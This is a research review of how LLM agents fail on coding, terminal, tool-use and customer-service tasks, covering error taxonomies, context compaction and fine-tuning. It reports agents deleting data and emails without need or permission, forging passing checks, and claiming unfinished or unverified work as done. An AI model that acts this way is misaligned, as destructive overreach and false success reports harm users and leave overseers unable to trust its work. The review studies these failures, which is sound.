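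About 84 per cent of failed coding and terminal runs ended on a step labelled correct, which Rahman and colleagues call silent failure. The figure is partly a result of the labelling, since a failed run with no marked mistakes ends on a "correct" step by definition. But it also fits the website example, where each page could be fine in itself but in the wrong place.

### Why the commonest mistakes start fewer failures

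Action faults, such as invalid commands, wrong parameters and repeated attempts, made up 45 per cent of all mistakes Rahman and colleagues classified but only 24 per cent of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning faults made up 35 per cent of all mistakes and 46 per cent of first mistakes.

One false belief can produce many bad actions. If an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed, it may issue five commands that the system rejects, and each counts as an action fault. The Gemini judge also recorded whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. It classed 69 per cent of reasoning faults as new, but only 35 per cent of action faults. The share of new mistakes fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a run to 39 per cent in the last.

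About 1,100 of the 3,144 action faults (35 per cent) were new mistakes rather than symptoms of earlier ones. That is more than the roughly 770 new faults in planning or 520 in reasoning, though the two judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new ($\kappa = 0.64$). The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that counting mistakes overstates the part bad commands play in starting failures.

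Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern. They judged that in 58 per cent of failures the agent had ignored, forgotten or misread available information, or had acted without checking. The most common single cause, at 31 per cent, was an unverified assumption about the task or the system. In one run, an agent read a message that the program `sudo` was not installed and concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder. It created the folder elsewhere, and the task failed. Missing knowledge of a subject or tool accounted for another 24 per cent of failures.

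### Coding and terminal agents

After a first mistake, coding agents still solved the task 72 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for terminal agents, even though coding agents failed to detect the mistake in 76 per cent of cases and terminal agents usually detected it. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing software test reveals an error the agent has missed, and a passing test confirms the fix. Many terminal tasks have no comparable check, so an agent may detect an error but have no way to check whether it has fixed it.

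The published counts suggest that feedback is only part of the explanation. They imply that agents solved roughly three-quarters of the coding runs that had no marked mistake, only slightly more than the share they solved of those that had one. In terminal work, the success rate without a marked mistake was about half. The coding mistakes may have been easier to repair, or many of them may have mattered little. Coding runs with a mistake also averaged 2.8 wrong steps, against 7.5 in terminal runs. Because the tasks also differ in difficulty, only an experiment that added or removed feedback on the same task could isolate its effect.

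Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether an agent recovered. Within coding and within terminal work, recovery rates for agents that noticed and agents that didn't differed by at most two percentage points. Science agents were bad at both noticing mistakes and recovering from them, but there were few science runs.

Rahman and colleagues found the same general pattern in all four harnesses used for coding and terminal work, and they conclude that tasks and feedback matter more than the harness. But the harness does affect success rates. In Zhao and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 per cent of tasks in one harness and 40 per cent of the same tasks in another.

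### Evidence that no agent used

Wang and colleagues asked whether failed runs contained enough information to stop the failure. They annotated 95 failed runs in which a team of agents, either several models or several copies of one model, divided up the work. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of question-answering runs, and 7 from another collection. In each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure.

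In the Who&When runs, that fault occurred at a median of 18 per cent of the way through, and the failing output appeared a further 67 per cent of the run later. Across the 95 runs, 42 per cent of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26 per cent were fabrications, such as reporting a check that no agent had made. Some faults occur only in teams of agents. In 10 runs, the managing agent gave the others a garbled or substituted task, so they worked on the wrong question from the start.

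In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88 per cent), no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the runs Wang and colleagues studied, and no response in any run fully removed the error. But the sample included only failed runs, and a run in which the agent had used the evidence to repair the error would probably have succeeded and been left out. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of coding agents. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in both (74 and 72 per cent), but agents responded to at least one in 92 per cent of the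 successful runs and 37 per cent of the failed ones. The labellers could see how each run ended, which may have influenced what they counted as a response. Even so, the gap is large, and it supports the view that many failing agents had the warning they needed.

A greater weakness of the team study is that instances of Claude, a language model, made the records, with no reported check by human labellers on the same task. Language models are poor at locating first mistakes. The best of six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the exact step in 27 per cent of faulty coding runs and 32 per cent of faulty terminal runs, although Scout, a small model they trained on such labels, did better. In *ReCast* (2026), three leading models each chose the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs, and their vote produced no consensus in 384. The Who&When runs are mostly shorter, which makes the job easier,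 and Claude's choice was within one step of the existing human label in 59 per cent of them. The general finding that faults occur early and evidence goes unused is credible, but human labelling could change the exact percentages.

### Harm in runs scored as solved

An agent can pass a test of the final result even if it did damage along the way. Rahman and colleagues searched every run, including the solved ones, for harmful actions. They used a keyword search to find candidates and a language model to judge each one in the context of the full run.

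The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, most often overwriting files, deleting data or destroying databases. It labelled all 65 unnecessary for the task and 75 per cent irreversible. In 97 per cent of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

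Depending on the judge, only 3 to 14 solved runs (roughly 0.3 to 1.2 per cent) contained an irreversible destructive action. That may still be too many for a company whose agents handle thousands of tasks a day. Labelling first mistakes doesn't reliably catch these actions either. In total, 54 per cent of the unsafe actions were labelled as correct steps, because a step can advance the task while destroying something else.

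The researchers also found that some agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check. This happened mostly in open-ended tasks resembling scientific work, where no automatic test would expose it. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26 per cent of their failed runs. It usually began when the run was already beyond recovery.

### Does the mix of failures change with task length?

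*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* is the only one of these studies that deliberately lengthens tasks. For web and operating-system work, its HORIZON benchmark starts from tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved, so that new failures would come from the added steps. A language-model judge sorted 1,995 failed runs into seven categories. On a sample of 40 runs, two people agreed at $\kappa = 0.61$, and the judge agreed with one of them at 0.84.

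The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. In one of their examples, an agent reads that a cancelled order cost $365.42, moves to another page, and then goes back to look for the amount again. Longer runs plausibly produce more failures of this kind. But the published results break failures down by type of work and by model, not by task length, so they don't show this shift.

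The figures also give little support to the study's conclusion that catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent stops applying an earlier instruction, is a main bottleneck. Forgetting and false assumptions together account for only 2.5 per cent of the GPT model's failures and 4.4 per cent of the Claude model's. Running out of memory for earlier results accounts for 18.3 per cent of the GPT model's failures but only 2.2 per cent of the Claude model's, which suggests that failures depend on the model as well as the length of the task.

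Planning errors were the most common kind for both models, accounting for 64.9 per cent of GPT's failures and 46.5 per cent of Claude's. Their share was highest in the robot tasks, at 94.9 per cent. In those tasks the model wrote a complete plan in advance and a simulator carried it out, so the model had no chance to misread or forget a result along the way and could make few errors except in planning.

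In Rahman and colleagues' data, the mix of mistakes changes within runs, which is different from a change between short and long tasks. Faults involving tools and set-up fell from 14 per cent of mistakes in the first third of a run to about 3 per cent in the last third. Late in the run, agents began to stop too early or check their work badly, but these faults made up only about a tenth of late mistakes.

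### Three ways to sort a failure

| | Rahman and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | HORIZON |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a label | Every wrong step | The earliest fault that led to the failure | The failed run |
| Categories | 10 families, 88 types | 7 kinds of origin, plus the phase of work and the information affected | 7 categories |
| Who labelled | People located mistakes; a language model sorted them | A language model | A language model, checked on 40 runs |
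| Largest category | Action faults, 45% of mistakes | Wrong decisions, 42% of runs | Planning errors, 65% (GPT) and 47% (Claude) of failures |
| Treatment of inherited errors | Marks each mistake as new or inherited | Traces the path from origin to symptom | Has a category for accumulated errors |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies label the same error differently. HORIZON counts a badly chosen or malformed command as a planning error, whereas Rahman and colleagues call it an action fault. Suppose the kettle agent picks the order from fourteen months ago and the shop's system rejects the refund. Rahman and colleagues would probably record a reasoning fault followed by an action fault. Wang and colleagues would record one wrong decision, and HORIZON's judge might label the failure a false assumption or a planning error.

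The findings on inherited errors and memory are harder to reconcile. Rahman and colleagues attribute most mistakes in the last third of a run to earlier ones, but HORIZON's category for accumulated errors contains almost no runs. When HORIZON's researchers labelled their own worked examples, they chose the cause nearest the turning point. If the judge did the same, the category would be nearly empty even if errors did accumulate. Memory faults make up 1.2 per cent of Rahman and colleagues' mistakes, far below HORIZON's figure for the GPT model. Different tasks and models could explain this gap, and so could the difference between counting steps and counting runs.

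MAST, a widely used taxonomy for teams of agents, sorts failures mainly by symptom. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organises 1,642 runs from seven systems into 14 types. These fall into three groups, which cover poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and missing or faulty checks (*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, 2026). Symptoms can be good at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agents approved a wrong result in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. But knowing the symptom is not enough to choose a repair. Wang and colleagues found the same checking failure in 44 of their runs, with five kinds of origin, including fabricated facts, misread results and garbled instructions. A better final check might catch all of these, but preventing them would take different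 changes. AgentErrorBench (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts errors by the part of the agent where they arise, though Rahman and colleagues describe its tasks as short or synthetic.

### Which agents these runs describe

Some failures in these collections came from the software around the agents. Who&When includes 58 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents with a coordinator. Wang and colleagues searched the raw text, without relying on the language-model annotator, and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinator in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25, so some published accounts of agents' mistakes actually describe software failures. The coding studies, by contrast, exclude many runs that a user would count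 as failures. Li and colleagues removed runs that timed out, and Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 that ended abnormally or never finished.

The models tested are also no longer new. Rahman and colleagues' coding and terminal runs used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, all from 2025, and only their small science set included 2026 models such as GPT-5.5. HORIZON's text names GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but some of its captions name GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it isn't certain which models produced those results. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, covers a wider range of model sizes, down to a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, and reports that some failure patterns recur across model families in about 10,000 runs.

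Most of these runs come from prompted general models. None of the main studies compared an agent's mistakes before and after training it on recorded runs, so they don't show what fine-tuning changes. Counting mistakes would be a poor way to find out. If a fine-tuned agent issued fewer invalid commands, it would make far fewer mistakes by Rahman and colleagues' count, but it might fail almost as often, because about three-quarters of first mistakes were of other kinds.

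## How do prompted agents fail?

A prompted agent can work only from what its model learned in training and what its context contains. If the shop's prompt doesn't name the database table that holds the orders, the model must look up the name or guess it. If the rule against refunding postage drops out of the context, only a check in the harness can stop the agent from breaking it. Hu and colleagues describe prompted agents as slower and less stable on long tasks. Missing information explains some of the instability, but sometimes the model fails to use information that is in its context.

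### Guessing instead of checking

For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by hand from KAMI, a benchmark of office tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. Three models each attempted ten tasks 30 times: Granite 4 Small (32 billion weights), Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) and DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion). They ran without extended reasoning and had at most 20 rounds per task, so the runs are short compared with those of coding agents. Roig found four recurring patterns of failure, which were acting before checking, replacing missing items with similar ones, distraction by irrelevant data, and fragile execution.

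Granite usually started its database tasks by querying a table called `orders`. The table was actually named `enterprise_orders`, which the agent could have found with one of its tools. In one task, Granite recovered from the resulting errors and answered correctly in 13 of 30 runs. In other runs it kept guessing column names, or dropped the filter for a region and reported the total for all regions. When instructed to begin with the tool that displays the database's structure, it succeeded in 30 of 30 runs.

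A wrong table name in a query produces an error, but a wrong value often produces a zero, which looks like an answer. Granite filtered for "SW", a region code it had made up, and reported the zero it got. A model that checks such values carefully in one setting may not do so in another. DeepSeek checked the region codes in 27 of 30 runs of an easier database task with a single question, and solved all 30. On the six-question task where Granite had made up its code, DeepSeek solved only 14 runs, partly because it checked some codes and not others. When similar data came in spreadsheet files, DeepSeek sometimes looked at only the first few lines and guessed the values to filter by, and it failed 10 of 30 runs.

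DeepSeek also had trouble with questions about companies that weren't in the database, for which the benchmark expected the answer 0. Sometimes DeepSeek reported figures for a company with a similar name, and sometimes it dropped the requested company from the query. Roig added a hint to inspect the database first and to answer 0 if the company was missing, and DeepSeek's success rate over 240 runs rose from 52.9 to 87.5 per cent. Part of that gain came from telling the agent the benchmark's convention for missing data, which it had no way of knowing. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the hint didn't mention, so the hint seems to have fixed little beyond the case it named.

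Irrelevant data caused trouble when it looked relevant. One task needed only three of the six tables in a database. One column already held the revenue from each order, but in 10 of 30 runs DeepSeek multiplied it by the product price from another table. Granite, a far smaller model, did almost as well, with 19 successes to DeepSeek's 20. Yet DeepSeek solved all 30 runs of a task in which three of the four spreadsheet files were irrelevant. A builder who can't remove a misleading table can explain in the prompt what the revenue column contains.

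Fragile execution mostly affected the weaker models. In one run, Granite left the closing brace off a tool call and failed to fix it in 19 further attempts. In another, it escaped line breaks incorrectly in its Python code. A test program that printed "Hello World" ran correctly, but Granite then stopped using code and wrote down a guessed total.

DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2 per cent on the full benchmark, while its predecessor V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4. Roig attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning, though the comparison can't separate its effect from that of other changes in training. The gap still shows how much a prompted agent's performance depends on the underlying model's training, which the agent's builder did not do.

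### Calling tools wrongly

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark built from 32 real applications, including email, an online shop and a cloud database. Its 108 tasks draw on 604 tools, compared with KAMI's 29, and the average task gives an agent about 70 of them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, solved 38.6 per cent of tasks per attempt and 20.4 per cent in all three attempts.

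The leading models rarely called tools that didn't exist, but all models made calls that failed when run, for example because of a wrong parameter or a missing file. Across models, the frequency of these execution errors did not correlate significantly with success. But Li and colleagues found that, within the same model, runs with tool-call errors usually succeeded less often than runs without them, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.

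These two findings are compatible. A model that explores a lot will trigger more errors than one that gives up early, and it can learn how a tool works from the error messages. But any single model will tend to make more errors on tasks that are hard for it. So the comparison within models doesn't show that the errors caused the failures, and a builder who only minimizes errors may be optimizing the wrong metric.

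Long tool results are a more likely cause of failure. Between 15 and 35 per cent of runs, depending on the model, included an overlong result, such as the raw code of a web page. The harness cut these results off at 100,000 characters and gave the agent a tool for paging through the rest, but most models still did worse in these runs. The tasks were often simple, like comparing prices, so difficulty is less likely to explain the gap.

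Tasks that took more turns were not always harder. Li and colleagues split the tasks into three groups by average number of turns and found no significant difference in difficulty between the middle and longest groups. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 even did better on the longest group. The researchers suspect that many agents fail by stopping before they have looked at everything. Grok Code Fast 1, for example, had to fill in one spreadsheet page for each year of the 1940s. After 66 turns it had filled in only 1940. It then noted that the same steps would work for the other years and declared the task complete.

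Li and colleagues expect unrelated tools to make tasks harder, and in their main tests they gave agents only the applications each task needed. KAMI always loaded web and version-control tools that no task required. In 9 of 30 runs of one spreadsheet task, Granite first tried to open a local file as a web page. It switched tools after the error, and KAMI has no matching runs without the extra tools, so it is unclear how much those tools hurt performance.

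### Rules the agent has but doesn't follow

Customer service is a harder test of instructions because the agent must follow a written policy throughout the conversation. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of an airline, shop or telephone company. The agent's prompt contained the policy throughout.

| GPT-5.4 | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
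|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 64% | 80% | 38% |
| Success in all four attempts (pass^4) | 46% | 60% | 19% |
| pass^4 with an external step tracker | 62% | 61% | 61% |

Telecom is the hardest domain because about 54 per cent of its policy requirements prescribe a sequence of steps, compared with 5 per cent or less in the other two domains. The agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on their phone, and check the result before moving on. It did much worse at this than at refusing forbidden requests, with a pass^4 of 4 per cent on telecom tasks that called for a permitted change and 44 per cent on those that called for a refusal.

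Kang and colleagues turned each policy into a graph of steps. Putting the graph in the agent's own prompt raised pass^4 from 25 to 33 per cent on a set of 40 telecom tasks, but lowered it from 58 to 35 per cent on 40 retail tasks. Their other method, the step tracker, keeps the graph outside the agent. Before each reply, a second instance of GPT-5.4 compares the conversation with the graph and sends the agent an instruction for the next step, while ordinary code stores the current position. This raised pass^4 on the telecom tasks to 68 per cent. The same setup reached only 35 per cent when it used the plain policy text instead of the graph.

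GPT-5.4 could therefore judge each step well enough when another program tracked which step it was on. The gain was largest in telecom, where the policy prescribes the most steps in order. On the full task sets, the tracker also raised pass^4 by 16 percentage points in airline but only about two in retail.

A model may also break a rule that it can recite. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) uses the term "knows-but-violates" for cases where a model restates its constraints with at least 80 per cent accuracy but its final proposal stretches or breaks one of them. The benchmark uses brainstorming conversations, not tool use, but the finding matters for agents too, because reminding a model of a rule won't help much if it can already repeat it.

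It is less clear that agents follow rules less and less as a conversation goes on. In stress tests of GPT-4o, *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) found that most violations happened by the fourth turn and became less likely after that. This may be a selection effect, since the conversations that last four turns without a violation are probably those whose rules the model follows best. In two-turn conversations, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that 80 to 100 per cent of compliant answers stayed compliant when the user asked the agent to double-check, although answers from one model, GLM, became less compliant. Neither result is strong evidence of how an agent behaves 200 tool calls into a task.

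### Rules lost in summaries

By that point the original instructions may no longer be in the context, because harnesses usually compact the history by replacing it with a model-written summary. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one model used as a coding agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next, averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem. *Slipstream* (2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens on complex tasks, and much earlier on some others, so compaction is now a routine part of long runs.

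In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30.

The before-and-after comparison changes two things at once, because the message to continue came only after the summary, but other results point to the summary. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8 per cent), compared with 28 of the 75 where it lost the rule (37 per cent). Even when the researchers kept the same summaries but restated the rule in the next user message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, down from 30. In at least one session, the summary had changed the task itself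 to deleting promotional email.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into histories that were mostly about 100,000 tokens long, and the summaries kept only 17 per cent of them on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81 per cent of instructions. The studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues placed their constraints at the start of long, often stitched-together histories. The mix of instructions also differed. Many of those in the coding sessions described the software the user wanted, and summaries lost only 6 per cent of these, compared with 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone.

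Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. A request not to touch a certain folder may also exist only in the conversation, whereas the agent can reread a half-finished program on disk.

A controlled test used a task with three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original program. The first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so an omitted rule is unlikely to return. Some of the increase may arise because runs with many summaries probably come mainly from the models that omit the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

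These losses barely affect benchmark scores. When Salle and colleagues varied the point of compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. But on one research-replication benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 38 per cent with the earliest compaction and about 60 per cent with later compaction. The cheating that the researchers saw began before the first summary, so losing the rules against cheating didn't explain it.

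Agents also lose track of their progress when summaries fail altogether. *T1* (2026) describes an RL training run for terminal agents in which a configuration error made 98.3 per cent of full summaries fail, so the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, and the average episode grew from 22 turns to 30. Because the fault was in the harness, it would affect a prompted agent in the same way.

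The most effective remedy in these studies is to preserve the rules separately instead of relying on the summary to keep them. Wang and colleagues had a small, 9-billion-parameter model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into a list and attach the list to each summary. The list held 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints. Compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50. Builders can instead use the harness to enforce any rule that code can check, such as a limit on refunds.

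### How much does wording matter?

Wang and colleagues also varied the wording of the same constraints. With one summarizing prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9 per cent of plainly worded constraints, 22 per cent of those introduced as important, and 19 per cent of those that began "For the rest of this session". Using both phrases raised the rate to 24 per cent. A different summarizing prompt also raised the rate for plainly worded constraints to 24 per cent. Emphasis helps, but retention also depends on the summarizing prompt, which the user doesn't control, and no phrasing made retention reliable. Constraints near the end of the history usually survived better than those at the start.

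Tool names seem to matter too, though the evidence is weaker. KAMI offered one tool for running a Python file and another for running Python code directly. Granite repeatedly called the file tool on scripts that didn't exist, such as `analyze.py`. It also did better on database tasks, where the tools had obvious names, than on spreadsheet tasks, where it had to work out that it should use Python. Roig sensibly concludes that builders should make the right tool obvious, but KAMI didn't test the same task with renamed tools or vary the worked examples, so it can't show how sensitive these agents are to either.

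### Letting a model improve the prompt

Writing a hint for every gap is slow, and builders can't foresee all of them. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, automate the job while the agent is working. After an error or a finished subtask, a language model reads the record and proposes two guidelines, such as "Define all variables in code snippets". The system picks the better one and decides whether it applies only to the current task or more generally. It then rebuilds the prompt as

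$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_{\text{base}} \oplus M_{\text{strat}} \oplus M_{\text{tact}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the original prompt, $M_{\text{strat}}$ the guidelines kept across tasks, $M_{\text{tact}}$ those for the current task, and $\oplus$ means adding text. A further step merges guidelines that overlap or conflict, so that the prompt doesn't grow without limit. About 61 per cent of the guidelines came from steps that had worked but could have been more efficient, and the rest from errors.

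On GAIA, the set of research questions, SCOPE raised the success rate from 33 to 57 per cent. Two earlier methods that also collect lessons in the prompt, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, reached 36 and 38 per cent. These scores count a task as solved if either of two runs succeeds. SCOPE used a different prompt for each run, one developed for speed and one for thoroughness. On their own, the prompts solved 45 and 46 per cent of tasks, so a single improved prompt added about 13 points, even compared with a static agent that had two attempts. The other 11 points came from counting both runs, which helps only if the user can tell which of the two answers is right.

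The gain on the longest tasks was small. On GAIA's hardest level, success rose from 6 of 26 tasks (23 per cent) to 8 (31 per cent). Pei and colleagues also report that the result depends on the confidence threshold for keeping a guideline permanently. The best of five settings gave 57 per cent, and the two extremes gave about 47. Since they compared the settings on the same benchmark, the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

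More computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Giving the static agent 50 per cent more steps raised its score by less than half a point, because it mostly repeated its errors. An agent that reflected after every step but kept no guidelines used twice as many model calls and improved by one point on a sample of 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. SCOPE raised the score on that sample from 15 to 36 per cent.

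The method used 152 per cent more input tokens, because every call includes the guidelines, but 39 per cent fewer output tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the total cost nearly doubles, but the cost per correct answer falls by about a fifth. Discounts for repeated input would make the method cheaper.

Results also varied with where the guidelines were placed in the prompt. In a single run, agents solved 46 per cent of GAIA tasks when all the guidelines were in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the task), 41 per cent when they were all in the user's message, and 36 per cent when they were divided between the two. Agents made the fewest errors with the guidelines in the user's message, but Pei and colleagues think they followed them too literally and stopped too soon. Each arrangement used its own generated guidelines, so the text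 differed as well as the position.

### What stronger models have outgrown

Pei and colleagues' logs from older models contain 70 calls to a tool named `final_answer`, even though the correct name was `final_answer_tool` and the error message listed it. Such mistakes, like Granite's missing brace, are now a poor guide to how the best models fail. The leading models on Toolathlon already seldom invented tool names in 2025, and a harness can reject a malformed call before it does any harm.

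Agents still make many errors with newer models. When Pei and colleagues replaced the older models with GPT-5.4, the static agent's GAIA score rose from 31 to 50 per cent, but it still made 1,083 errors in 165 tasks, down from 1,714. With SCOPE, the errors fell to 473 and the score rose to 67 per cent. The error counts are rough because the paper gives two different totals for the older agent with SCOPE. They also don't separate malformed calls from other errors. But the stronger model's score improved at least as much with a better prompt as the weaker one's had, by about 17 points compared with 15. GPT-5.4 also succeeded in all four attempts on only 19 per cent of the telecom tasks, with the whole policy in its prompt.

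## Which errors does fine-tuning remove, and which does it leave or add?

Even when the same model is compared before and after fine-tuning, an improvement may reflect what the teacher model knew about the tasks as well as practice in using tools. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a coding model solved 15.3 per cent of a set of software repairs after training on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the researchers added 868 of the model's own successful runs and retrained the base model on the mixture, it solved only 8.7 per cent, so whether extra successful runs help can depend on which model produced them.

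Many tests also resemble the training tasks. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on repairs to Python software. Its success rate rose from about 7 to 40 per cent on a Python benchmark, but only from 6.5 to 8.4 per cent on a benchmark covering nine other languages. The models in these studies are also small, mostly with 4 to 34 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

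### Short searches

In *FireAct* (2023), Chen and colleagues tested agents that searched Google to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. Prompted with worked examples, GPT-3.5 gave exactly the expected answer to 31.4 per cent of 500 questions. After fine-tuning on 500 successful GPT-4 runs, it scored 39.2 per cent. Llama-2-7B, the weakest model, gained more, rising from 14.8 to 26.2 per cent. Some of these gains may come from learning to phrase answers, since the scoring required an exact match and the training runs showed the expected style.

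The gap between the prompted and fine-tuned agents widened when the search tool became unreliable. In one test, each search had a 50 per cent chance of returning "None". The prompted agent's score fell to 20.8 per cent and the fine-tuned agent's to 33.6 per cent. When the faulty searches returned results from unrelated queries instead, the prompted agent scored 22.6 per cent and the fine-tuned agent 37.2 per cent.

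Chen and colleagues suggest that the runs used for training contained bad searches, along with GPT-4's successful responses to them. A handful of examples in a prompt can't cover as many situations. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have removed the runs with bad searches and trained the model again.

The tasks were also very short. The fine-tuned agent averaged about three rounds per question, and the harness stopped every run at eleven. An agent that gets an empty search result can search again, since the failed search changes nothing outside the context. Retrying doesn't undo an action such as refunding the wrong item, so these results provide little evidence about mistakes with lasting effects.

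Even on these short tasks, the trained agent sometimes got stuck. In one run it kept searching for phrases that ended in "during the Libyan Civil War" and found nothing useful. Another version, also trained on 47 runs in which GPT-4 had paused to reflect, changed the phrase to "during his rule" and found the answer. But the reflective runs didn't raise the overall score, which was 38.8 per cent with them and 39.4 per cent without.

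### Invented and malformed calls

Fine-tuning seems well suited to preventing invented and malformed calls, because every training example shows correct ones. To make sure the calls in their training data were correct, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, ran sequences of tools, kept those that worked, and then had a language model write a request that each sequence would satisfy. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 held-out tasks involving finance, research projects, supply chains and music. Each run was limited to eight turns.

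| Model | Calls to invented tools | Malformed calls | Tasks with a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning off | 18.05% | 0.45% | 21.0% |
| 4B, reasoning on | 3.19% | 2.58% | 41.0% |
| 4B, reasoning on, after SFT | 0.23% | 0% | 59.5% |
| 9B, reasoning off | 17.25% | 1.56% | 25.0% |
| 9B, reasoning on | 0.08% | 0% | 53.5% |
| 9B, reasoning on, after SFT | 0.07% | 0% | 86.0% |

Turning on written reasoning, which requires no training, accounted for more than four-fifths of the drop in invented tools in the 4B model and nearly all of it in the 9B model. A builder who compared the fine-tuned 9B model with the non-reasoning version would mistakenly credit training with the effect of reasoning. The starting rate also depends on the test. In a second comparison by Ouajdi and colleagues, the reasoning 4B model invented tools in about 0.3 per cent of calls before fine-tuning.

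After fine-tuning, the 9B model gave a final answer much more often and made fewer calls per task (4.0 instead of 5.5), but its answers were not clearly more accurate. The share of expected numbers that appeared in the right place rose from 5.9 to 8.3 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. This measure compares numbers in order of appearance, so a correct answer in a different order scores badly. Still, if unfinished tasks score zero, the model's finished answers were on average no more accurate than before.

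What the models were trained to reproduce mattered more than their size. The results in the table come from training on tool calls and final answers only. When Ouajdi and colleagues also trained the 9B model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning, it still almost never called nonexistent tools and averaged 6.7 valid calls per task, but it gave a final answer on only 17.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 53.5 per cent before training. This may be because a language model wrote the reasoning afterwards to explain calls already on record. Such text justifies a decision without showing how to make it or how to tell when the task is finished.

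### Loops

Fine-tuning reduces repetition less reliably. Pan and colleagues counted a run as stuck if the agent took the same action three times in a row. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, fine-tuning cut the share of stuck runs from 39.6 to 21.0 per cent for a 7B model, from 32.1 to 21.3 for a 14B model and from 29.4 to 23.8 for a 32B model. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, the share fell for the two smaller models but rose slightly for the 32B model, from 16.7 to 18.1 per cent. The 32B model's runs also nearly doubled in length, from 16 to 29 turns, which gave it more chances to repeat itself.

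On both benchmarks, the 7B model's looping fell most after fine-tuning, but its success rate rose least, by about 9 percentage points. The 32B model's looping changed least, and its success rate rose most, by 12 to 14 points. Larger models may learn more from the same runs, but the pattern suggests that fine-tuning helps mainly in ways other than breaking loops.

Yang and colleagues trained their agent on ten times as many runs, 5,016 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it still repeated itself. In more than 25 per cent of its runs, it issued at least ten commands of the same kind in a row, compared with under 4 per cent for Claude. They didn't compare this rate with the untrained model's, so it's unclear whether training increased or reduced repetition. Their definition ignores a command's arguments, so opening ten different files counts as repetition, and most of the longest sequences consisted of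 viewing files. The harness may have contributed, because it showed the trained agent only the five most recent tool results, so the agent might have reopened files whose contents had dropped out of its context.

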